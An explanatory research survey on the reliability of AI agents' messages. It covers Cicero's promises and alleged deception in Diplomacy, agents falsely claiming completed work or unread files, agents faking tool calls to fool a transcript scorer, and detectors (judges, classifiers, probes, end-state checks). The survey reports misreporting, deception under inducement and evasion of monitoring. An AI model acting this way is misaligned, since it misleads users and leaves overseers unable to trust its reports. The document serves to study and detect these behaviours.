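| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| Conversation and board | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Adding the intent cut the number of messages that contradicted the plan from 21 to 9. It made only four more messages consistent with the board, which could easily be chance, so most of the improvement in consistency with the board came from including the board.

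Messages from the version that was not given the plan were still consistent with it 83% of the time, probably because many messages mention no particular move and the best move is often obvious from the board. The 92.86% figure includes messages such as friendly greetings, which cannot contradict a plan, so it is not the share of Cicero's promises that matched its plans. The experts also picked the situations for being interesting, so these situations may have been harder than usual.

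The intent filter then removes some of the remaining contradictions. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan and rejected 24% of all messages. If the dialogue model wrote 1,000 messages and 71 contradicted the plan, as in the ratings above, the filter would reject about 240 messages, including about 46 of the 71. The other 25 would make up about 3% of the 760 messages left. Cicero sent about 132 messages per game, so roughly four per game would contradict the plan. This is an estimate, since the two tests used different messages and the other filters may catch a few more.

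### Sincere promises that Cicero breaks

Even a message that matches an agent's plan perfectly is reliable only while the agent keeps that plan. Suppose Cicero is playing Germany in the exchange about Sweden.

| Moment | Cicero's plan for its fleet | Message to England |
|---|---|---|
| England offers support | Move to Sweden | "I'll move to Sweden." |
| France sends a hostile message | Move to Denmark | None |
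| The turn ends | Move to Denmark | None |

Cicero's promise was sincere when sent, but Cicero later broke it. England's fleet wasted its turn on the support order, just as it would have if Cicero had been lying.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how strongly a plan can depend on the next reply. In one position, Cicero, playing France, had just proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero planned to withdraw its fleet and began moving its armies away from the coast. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero planned to use the same fleet to attack Edinburgh.

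A promise does carry some weight in Cicero's choice of move, because people who have just promised a move usually make it, which raises τ for that move. If a is the promised move and b is an alternative, Cicero switches to b when

u(b) − u(a) > λ ln(τ(a)/τ(b))

For its own moves, Cicero uses λ = 0.003. Even if a person in its position would be 100 times as likely to play a as b, the right-hand side is 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. If u measures a player's share of the final score, Cicero would break the promise for an expected gain of about 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller λ here than when predicting other players so that Cicero could depart further from human play.

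This calculation leaves out the trust Cicero loses when it breaks a promise. Cicero models dialogue only in terms of moves in the current turn and does not model how its messages affect later relationships. A larger λ would make it keep more promises, but it would presumably score fewer points.

Promises about later turns are even less grounded in Cicero's plans, because the planner chooses moves only for the current turn and a model that imitates people fills in the rest of the intent. In a sample dialogue that Meta published, Italy tells Cicero that it will need help in 1902, and Cicero replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" When it wrote this, Cicero had guessed what a human would do in 1902 but had not decided to help.

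### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." In a December 2022 online question-and-answer session, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero sometimes fails to follow through because it "may change its mind," but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Meta also promoted Cicero's "use of honesty" as one of its strengths as a player.

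In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues accuse Cicero of premeditated deception. Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before reassuring England.

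The order of the messages is strong evidence against an innocent explanation, but it doesn't quite rule one out. Cicero replans after every message, so its plan could have turned friendly and then hostile again. It seems more likely that the plan stayed hostile and the reassurance got past the intent filter, which misses about a third of contradictions. An offer to help "if anyone" attacks may be especially hard to catch, because an intent lists moves, not conditions. The value filter would then probably have passed the message, since a reassured England was easier to attack. A log of Cicero's plan when it wrote to England would show which happened.

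The two sides also mean different things by honesty. Meta considers Cicero honest if its messages match its plans at the time. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth, and their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. By this definition, Cicero could be deceptive even if all its messages matched its plans. However, Park and colleagues give selected examples and don't measure how often Cicero deceived people. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero broke commitments in a smaller share of its messages than people did, which makes it hard to call Cicero an unusually treacherous player.

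*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero as deceptive, based on what it causes other players to accept, not what its designers intended. The paper calls this classification "unambiguous" under the definition by Ward and colleagues. That is too strong, because the definition's conditions on intention and belief have to be checked for each message. The paper's stronger evidence is the value filter, which chooses messages partly for their effect on the other players and so helps to conceal hostile plans.

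*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, as saying that Cicero generally would not lie about what it was doing. In his account, when Cicero planned to betray a player, the dialogue model wrote honest messages about the plan, the value filter rejected all of them, and Cicero stopped writing to that player. This also explains why allies might never hear about a change of plan, since an honest update would often warn them.

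According to Zijlstra, Cicero would quite often open the next turn with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time," and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this and kept working with Cicero. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned the excuse from human players, who often say such things after a silence. But Cicero replans whenever a message arrives, so if the message came before the end of the turn, the excuse was false. The intent filter couldn't catch this, because an excuse about last turn's messages doesn't contradict any planned move.

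Zijlstra gives no figures, and he was describing a system he had worked on, but his account fits the design better than either "largely honest" or "expert liar," the label that Park and colleagues use. Cicero was fairly honest about its orders for the current turn because the design tied its messages to those orders. The design had no comparable link for alliances, excuses or Cicero's own identity. For example, Cicero misrepresented its identity when it said it had been on the phone with a girlfriend. In the online league, the researchers chose not to tell the other players in each game that one player was an AI.

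*we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Meta's original paper flagged none of these deceptions. The paper acknowledges that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but treats them as mistakes.

An agent can also mislead through its moves, and making Cicero's sentences honest would not prevent that. Meta's related system Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which served no tactical purpose, and he took this as an offer of friendship. When he left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

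### Promises by general-purpose models

General-purpose language models usually have no separate planner that determines both their messages and their actions. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, the models negotiated before submitting their orders. Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, and varied widely with the kind of promise.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
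|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

In a related set of games, the software rejected 6 to 14% of the orders that models submitted. A rejected order can turn into a hold, which breaks a promise of support but not a promise of peace. The broken promises in the first two columns are therefore better evidence that a model chose to do something else, whether it had lied or changed its mind.

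Those two columns also account for most of the gap between Gemini and Kimi. The two models broke promises to attack or support at similar rates, but Kimi broke promises of peace and neutrality more than twice as often. Kimi also made more promises to join attacks, which every model often broke. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but still broken each kind as often as it did, its overall rate of broken promises would have fallen only from about 51% to 48%.

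The GPT-4o judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which adds considerable uncertainty. The judges were copies of one model with different amounts of randomness, so even perfect agreement would have shown only that GPT-4o was consistent. Each model also played only eight games, always as France.

These rates can't show whether Cicero's design makes it keep more promises, because its much lower rate is a share of all messages. Bakhtin and colleagues' comparison measured whether messages matched the plan at the time, not whether Cicero later kept its promises, so it can't show this either. A fair test would run the same planner with and without the intents and count the promises it kept.

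### Apologies and commitments without a plan

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models that apologise then behave better. The researchers told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate. The prompts described a repeated game, but each trial was separate and ended after that choice. They ran 8,640 trials with four models.

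| Model | Previous round | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | It had betrayed its partner | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both had defected | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Its partner had betrayed it | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Both had defected | 49% | 94% |

An apology from Claude was a good sign for cooperation if Claude had defected, but a bad sign if its partner had defected against it. An apology from Mistral was a bad sign after mutual defection. Mistral still apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and in all 30 trials without earlier history, both copies then defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated at least 96% of the time after apologising for a betrayal, but their partners cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time, respectively.

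Models also gave a reason for their decision. When Mistral had betrayed its partner and gave repairing trust as its reason, both copies defected in about 49% of trials, compared with about 21% for Claude. These are associations, since the models chose when to apologise, and the researchers make no claim about sincerity. An apology is also not quite a promise to cooperate, and because each copy saw the other's response before acting, a model could have intended to cooperate and then decided against it.

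A general statement of principle may reveal even less. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. A judging model rated the answer as a strong commitment to policy in every run. The models were then put under some pressure in a specific case and chose from a list of options. In the main condition, they broke the policy in 2.9% of runs (Gemma 4 31B), 5.5% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 6.2% (GLM 5.3 Flash).

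Most runs therefore kept the commitment, but the models made it in every run, so it didn't help predict which runs would keep it. The decisions were also multiple-choice answers, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do with real tools.

Acting first does not guarantee that an agent's words are reliable either. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models requests designed to get round their safeguards, and found that models sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. Even when the instructions stressed safety, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs. The researchers scored the message that followed the tool calls, so the model had already acted when it refused. Some of these models may have looked at the data and then decided not to pass it on, but a reader who saw only the refusal would reasonably assume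 that the model had never touched the data.

For a message to be reliable, the action has to determine its content. The poker players in Wang's study came close to this when they had to write down a decision just before acting, and they rarely contradicted it. Deciding first is not enough when the message reports an outcome. If an agent writes "your refund has been processed" because it has decided to issue the refund, the message will be false whenever the payment tool fails. The agent should write the message from the tool's result, though a faulty tool could return a wrong result.

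### Four causes of a broken promise

When Germany promises to move its fleet to Sweden and the fleet goes elsewhere, Germany may have changed its plan, bungled the order or the message, misunderstood the rules, or lied. Comparing the promise with the final orders doesn't show which of these happened. A log of Germany's plan at the moment it wrote the promise would help, because an auditor could then compare the promise with the plan, and the plan with the final orders.

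| Cause | Message compared with the plan at the time | That plan compared with the final orders |
|---|---|---|
| Changed plan | Match | Different, because a new plan replaced it |
| Incompetence, in the order | Match | Different, although the plan never changed |
| Incompetence, in the message | Different | Usually match |
| Misread rules | Match | The plan required an impossible move |
| Deceit | Different | Usually match |

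To tell whether the agent changed its plan or made a mistake in its order, the auditor also needs the later plans and the order the agent tried to submit. In Duffy and colleagues' games, for example, the auditor would need the rejected order as well as the hold that replaced it. The auditor could then check the rules of the game to see whether the original plan was possible.

If an agent made a sincere promise and later changed its mind, a log of the plan behind each message would show that it didn't lie, at least about its move. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's planned moves. If their log includes the plan behind each message, someone could use it to check which of the 53 commitments to people that Cicero apparently broke were sincere when it made them.

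Deceit and a badly worded message look the same in the log, because in both cases the message differs from the plan. One way to separate them is to collect many such messages and check whom they helped. Lies should mostly help the speaker, while honest mistakes should hurt the speaker about as often as they help. But this test would be biased against Cicero, because Cicero's value filter rejects messages that would hurt it. The mistakes that get through would tend to favour Cicero even if they were all accidental.

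The log is also reliable only to the extent that the recorded plan determines the action. Cicero's orders are its last recorded plan, so there is little doubt that the plan controls what it does. A general-purpose model's private note doesn't give the same assurance, because the model may ignore the note when it chooses its orders.

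## Can a false report be caught without looking at the environment?

A company usually has a transcript of its support agent's conversation, perhaps with the tool calls, but rarely a log of what the agent planned when it wrote "your refund has been processed." The company could look up the refund, but to judge the whole conversation it would also have to know what the database should contain, and nobody writes that down for real customers. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), companies most often ask a language model whether the agent succeeded.

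### How often agents falsely claim success

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the customer-service test that compares the final state with the one each task requires. The eight models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, failed 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. For example, "successfully" or "has been processed" marked a false success, and "I cannot" marked an honest failure. Advani classed messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous.

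| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in the airline and the shop, and 0.4% in telecom.

The phrases don't prove that a particular claim was false. An agent that refunded one item but forgot to exchange another would fail the task, and its true message about the refund would count as a false success. This seems to have been a minor problem, since human reviewers who read the full transcripts confirmed 92 of 100 such labels.

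In the telecom tasks, the customer can see whether the phone works, so a false claim is easy to challenge. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of this kind and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

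Advani also used AppWorld, where an agent's recorded "success" or "fail" can be checked against separate tests. The runs came from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder). Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, so Advani kept only the two that sometimes reported failure. Of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success." The two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of those reports were false.

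The agents in *CURA* (2026), which operate a computer for the user, were far more reliable. When they claimed to have finished, they were right 267 times out of 331, though less often in longer runs, where a user has the most to check.

### Judges that read the transcript

Advani asked five language models to judge 295 of the τ²-bench runs, using five different prompts. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. Its AUROC for telling false successes from true ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help (0.63).

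The judges tended to believe confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with an honest admission 0.27 to 0.36 closer to failure than runs with a confident claim. Some gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But a company that scored its agents this way would reward them for hiding failures.

Confident language can't be the whole explanation, since removing the closing message helped so little. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* describes a judge that scored 0.43 on the earlier τ-bench, and offers another reason. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a correct run can end with the same polite handover as a run where the agent left something undone.

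On AppWorld, Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5. The judges' low scores, none above 0.54, are therefore not evidence of the same weakness.

Judges do better when they can see some of the environment. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges that saw screenshots from agents operating a phone. When the researchers picked a judge by its results on other tests, it was right about 86 to 92% of the time. Its errors included missing successes that left no visible trace, such as a setting that changed internally.

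### How word counts beat the judges

Advani then trained much simpler programs and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. The program for τ²-bench used counts of words and word pairs in the agent's closing message and reached an AUROC of about 0.83. The program for AppWorld used counts of the agent's calls to the apps and reached about 0.95.

Counting words could work better than reading the messages because the word counter's training labels came from the environment. It did not check whether a refund existed, and the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another, but it could learn which words tended to go with failure. If agents botched refunds more often than cancellations, for example, "refund of" would become a warning sign, even if most messages containing it were true. The judges had no labelled examples to learn this from.

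Such correlations hold only where conditions stay similar. When Advani left one model out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC was still about 0.9. When the classifiers were trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. Someone therefore has to check the environment at least for a while before the word counter can replace those checks.

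The labels also raise a problem of circularity. Advani chose the false successes by phrases such as "has been processed," but did not choose the true successes that way. A classifier could score well just by recognising those phrases, and "has been" and "successfully" were its two most important features. Advani ran three controls:

- Removing the 30 most important features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001.
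- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- The AppWorld labels came from a database field and separate tests, and not from the agent's wording.

These controls are weaker than they look. In the test that removed features, the same tasks appeared in the training and test sets, so the classifier could have recognised tasks that agents usually fail. All 1,879 of the AppWorld classifier's runs were failures, so it had no true claims of success to learn from. It learned only to distinguish agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which an auditor could do by reading the status field. The 0.95 is therefore not evidence that a sequence of calls can expose a false report. A better control for τ²-bench would compare false successes only with true successes that use the same phrases.

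Advani recommends the classifier for choosing which runs a person should review. If it flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags are false alarms. The best judge found only 13%, but the comparison is unfair. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 47% of the judge's. When 47% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 21% of the false successes. The difference in AUROC is a fairer comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

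An agent could probably also evade the classifier by changing its writing style. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. That turned all 50 runs into false successes, but the classifier flagged only 10.

### When the transcript is enough

When a false report is about the agent's own actions, the transcript can be better evidence than the environment. For example, reading a file does not change it, so only the transcript can show whether an agent read it.

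In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this fact to build OverclaimBench. They define an overclaim as a final response that reports work the agent's transcript shows it did not do. Twelve models each took on file reviews, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The five reviews covered 100 to 519 files each. Nothing was broken, nobody put the agents under pressure, and the prompt asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

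To measure which files the agents had read, a program listed every line that appeared in only one file. A file counted as read if any of its unique lines appeared in the results of a tool call, even one made by a subagent. A filename alone did not count. This standard is generous, since in 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, the agents had seen fewer than half of the lines.

The agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files.

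| What the agent told the user | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| (Every file read) | 366 | – | 32.4% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. That was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents.

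A language model still has to interpret the reports. Smyth and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 each report with a list of the unread files and asked whether the agent had claimed to read everything. This is much easier than what Advani's judges had to do, because the model didn't need to work out what the agent had done. They collected eight verdicts on each incomplete run, and all eight agreed on 91% of these runs. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that it was right. Most disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or merely failed to mention the unread files, which hardly affects the 80.4% figure.

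The unread files mattered, as the planted defects show. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to recognise it, and 2% of the time when they had not. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that had read every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to check the unread files.

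Requiring agents to use subagents made reviews more complete. Smyth and colleagues stress that reporting did not become more honest, since the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all reviews that were misleading fell from 46% to about 31%, which is an improvement for users.

The researchers made the reviews long and scattered the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. The rates therefore don't apply to agents' work in general. In a sample closer to ordinary work, Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

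Yang and colleagues' detector was much more accurate than Advani's judges, though it ran on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Its task was also easier in one respect, because people labelled the claims using the same records the detector saw, and the researchers excluded claims that those records could not settle. The result shows that a strong model can find a contradiction when the record contains one.

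Even a detailed record can support the wrong conclusion. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The agent had done all of this work, but it had uploaded the code to a different repository from the one the user's request was about. Another agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after a health check of the previous version.

### Temptation and the chance of being caught

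The agents in OverclaimBench overclaimed without any special reason to. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when they have one. It contains 1,532 pairs of tasks across 28 professional settings. The two tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds a threat, a reward, weak oversight or a conflicting demand. One kind of task tests whether an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file does not exist. Claude Fable 5 was given the facts and judged the runs, and it agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers on 97 of 100.

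| Type of task | Deceptive runs, neutral version | Deceptive runs, with an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% |

These are averages over nine models. Xu and colleagues suggest that inducements had less effect in coding because tests can expose a false claim about code. This explanation would fit the low rate of false success in telecom. But coding differs from the other tasks in many ways, and some models showed the opposite pattern. With an inducement, Claude Sonnet 5 was deceptive in 68% of coding tasks and 36% of tool tasks.

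Good behaviour in the neutral version did not predict how a model would respond to temptation. In the long projects, Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3% in the neutral version to nearly 100% under temptation. Stronger temptation did not always increase deception. In a separate test of Claude Opus 5, deceptive runs fell from 59% to 19% when the number of inducements rose from one to four, while outright refusals rose from 24% to 57%. The model may have found the prompts with more inducements suspicious.

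### Looking at activations

If a model's activations differ when it writes a false report, a probe might catch the report without access to the environment. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song et al., 2026) tested this on three small open-weight models. Some of the tasks could be done. In the others, the reading tool was broken, the file was irrelevant or the document did not exist, so the agent had to either admit the problem or hide it. Of 3,210 runs, 940 ended in a false report.

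The probe combined activations from the first step, the last few steps before the report, and the step that produced the report. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, while the best language-model judge scored at most 0.84. But 1,431 of the 2,270 honest runs were successes on a separate set of tasks that the agent could complete. Much of the probe's score could therefore have come from detecting that a task had gone wrong, whether or not the agent reported the failure.

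It also failed on some unfamiliar tasks. For Qwen3-8B, a probe not trained on web searches scored 0.50 on them, no better than guessing, but a few labelled examples raised the score to 0.84. In another case, a user asked for the final ingredient of a recipe in a presentation that contained only random text. The agent answered "Philosopher's Stone," and the probe estimated the risk of a false report at 0.04%.

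Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct agents. Whenever the estimated risk passed 50%, the system told the agent to review its evidence before going on. When the prompt urged the agent not to give up, this cut Qwen3-8B's rate of false reports from 81% to 20%. Without the probe, replacing that prompt with an instruction to report any limits still cut the rate to 33%. Combining the instruction with the probe brought it down to 10%. The researchers tested the correction only on impossible tasks, so they didn't measure how often it would make an agent deny having done work it had completed.

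A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive runs when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Even the 2% rate may be too high, because a run has many turns. If errors on different turns were independent, about a third of honest 20-turn runs would have at least one false alarm.

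The activations in that test came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents, so they can't show what Gemini believed when it wrote its reports. The probe was in effect another transcript judge, but it used GLM's activations instead of a written verdict.

Probes on the agent itself need access to its activations, which a company that rents a model through an online service normally doesn't have. Each model also needs its own probe, trained on labelled runs.

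### What developers and METR have found

Developers now check whether their own models falsely claim to have completed work. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards, or safety reports, for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims." Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

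OpenAI had seen a similar problem in its earlier model o3, and blamed training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. To fix it, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues still found that 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. The fix may still have worked on impossible tasks. The file reviews were possible but tedious, and a model can learn to admit that it could not do something without learning to admit that it stopped early.

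OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. The figure covers misalignment in general, so false claims of success may have fallen by more or less than half. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the drop could come from behaviour that the monitor missed. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often obeys instructions to lie.

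METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also found that models overclaim and that they cheat more on its hardest tasks. It investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Smyth and colleagues recount that the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Checking a report against the transcript is therefore reliable only if something outside the agent's control records the tool calls.

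### A second party who can see the state

The telecom result suggests giving someone other than the agent a view of the environment, but that person can catch false reports only about the parts they can see. In a shop task described in *GAUGE* (2026), a customer wanted all pending T-shirt orders changed. The agent announced that "both modifications" were complete, and the simulated customer, who couldn't see the order database, left satisfied. Human reviewers gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction, but the agent had left one of the orders unchanged. Similarly, a telecom customer may see that the phone works but can't see whether the agent gave the true cause of the fault.

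A second agent adds little if it only repeats the first agent's claim, as Claude Opus 5 sometimes does with its subagents' claims. It has to inspect the environment itself, as the separate checker in *StateAct* does.

### Reports that cite the supporting action

A company could require an agent to attach a log entry to every claim. If the agent told a customer "your refund has been processed," for example, it would have to attach the payment tool's response. A program could then reject any claim whose entry is missing. This would catch an agent that announced a refund without calling the tool, and it would save an auditor from searching a long transcript.

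A genuine entry may not support the claim, as with the health check on the old version of the website. An entry may also record another claim instead of an observation. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) describes a re-check of ten fixes that agents had recorded as done, and 40% of the claims about code failed. The sample is tiny, but the danger is general because an agent can cite its own earlier statement as evidence.

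An agent can also cite a test it wrote itself. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 tasks that an agent running on the model Kimi K3 failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in every report it stated that it had verified all the requirements. It could not see the official tests, so it had written its own. In three cases, its checks revealed a discrepancy, which it blamed on something other than its work.

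Tool responses can be wrong too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with tools that return an error even though the action went through. If a refund tool does this, an agent that trusts the error may report a failure that did not happen, or retry and refund the customer twice. The paper proposes checking whether the refund exists before retrying.

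Finally, citations support only what a report includes. An agent that read 136 of 221 files could cite a log entry for each file it read and never mention the other 85. To find the omission, the auditor needs the full list of files, as in OverclaimBench.

### Automatic checks of the end state

The most direct way to catch a false report is to test the environment whenever an agent claims to have finished. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It declared the task done after filling in eight. An automatic check rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

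Such checks are hard to write for less tidy tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that built tasks together with programs to check them. Each checker first had to accept a correct solution and reject an agent that did nothing. A reviewer then rejected 638 checkers that had passed this test. The most common fault, found in 565 of 1,451 rounds of building, was a checker that rewarded a shortcut. In 323 rounds, the checker did not test what the task required. Such a checker would accept an agent's faulty work along with its false report about that work.

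Checking the end state also can't confirm claims about how the agent got there, such as "I checked your eligibility." Agents may often break rules on the way to the right end state. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues, which found that 27 to 78% of runs τ-bench had scored as successes broke some procedural rule. The violations included skipped policy checks and invented communications. Cao and colleagues relied partly on language models to find them, so the figures depend on how accurately those models judged the transcripts.

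For rules like these, the check must also cover the action record. A program can easily confirm that an eligibility lookup came before the refund, provided someone wrote down the rule in advance and the agent could not edit the log. It is harder to confirm that the agent explained the policy correctly or obtained real consent, because someone again has to interpret the conversation.

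## How can one tell that a message changed what the hearer did?

When Germany makes a move that England asked for, the order sheet doesn't show whether the request had any effect. To find out, one would have to compare the turn with a hypothetical one that was identical except that England didn't ask.

Let Y₁ be 1 if the hearer makes the suggested move after receiving the message and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y₀ be the same for the turn without the message. The persuasive effect is

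Y₁ − Y₀

A message's effect on a move is 1 if it caused the hearer to make the move, 0 if it changed nothing, and −1 if it stopped the hearer from making a move it would otherwise have made. Nobody can observe what the hearer does both with and without the message on the same turn, so every measure of persuasion needs a substitute for Y₀, what the hearer would have done without the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues used the hearer's plan from before the talks and found success rates of 21.1% for people persuading people and 10.9% for Cicero persuading people.

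### Errors from using the earlier plan

Suppose players send 200 requests and the hearers follow 60 of them. In 40 of those cases the hearer had already planned the move, so the hearer switched to the requested move after only 20 requests, or 10%. Now suppose someone could replay those 20 turns without the request, and in 8 of them the hearer still switches, perhaps because another player suggests the move. Then only 12 requests, or 6%, changed what the hearer did.

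Comparing plans with orders also misses some successes. Germany may plan to go to Sweden, waver when France offers it a better deal, and go to Sweden after all because England asks. Its plan and its orders match, so the comparison doesn't count England's request as a success. A request can backfire if it makes the hearer suspicious. The table adds invented figures for both cases.

| What the hearer did | Requests | Would have made the move without the request |
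|---|---|---|
| Planned the move and made it | 40 | 35 |
| Had not planned the move but made it | 20 | 8 |
| Did not make the move | 140 | 3 |

Without the requests, the hearers would have made the suggested moves 46 times instead of 60. The full effect is therefore 14 in 200, or 7%. With more wavering hearers, the effect could easily exceed the 10% estimated from the plans.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to count two kinds of success in changing beliefs. People who start out opposed to the model's position can "flip," while those who start neutral or in agreement can only have their belief strengthened. The study compares each group with people who did not talk to an AI.

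Errors in the substitute for Y₀ can also distort comparisons between speakers. If five percentage points of each published success rate came from players who would have switched anyway, the true rates would be about 16% for people and 6% for Cicero. People would then be nearly three times as persuasive as Cicero, rather than about twice.

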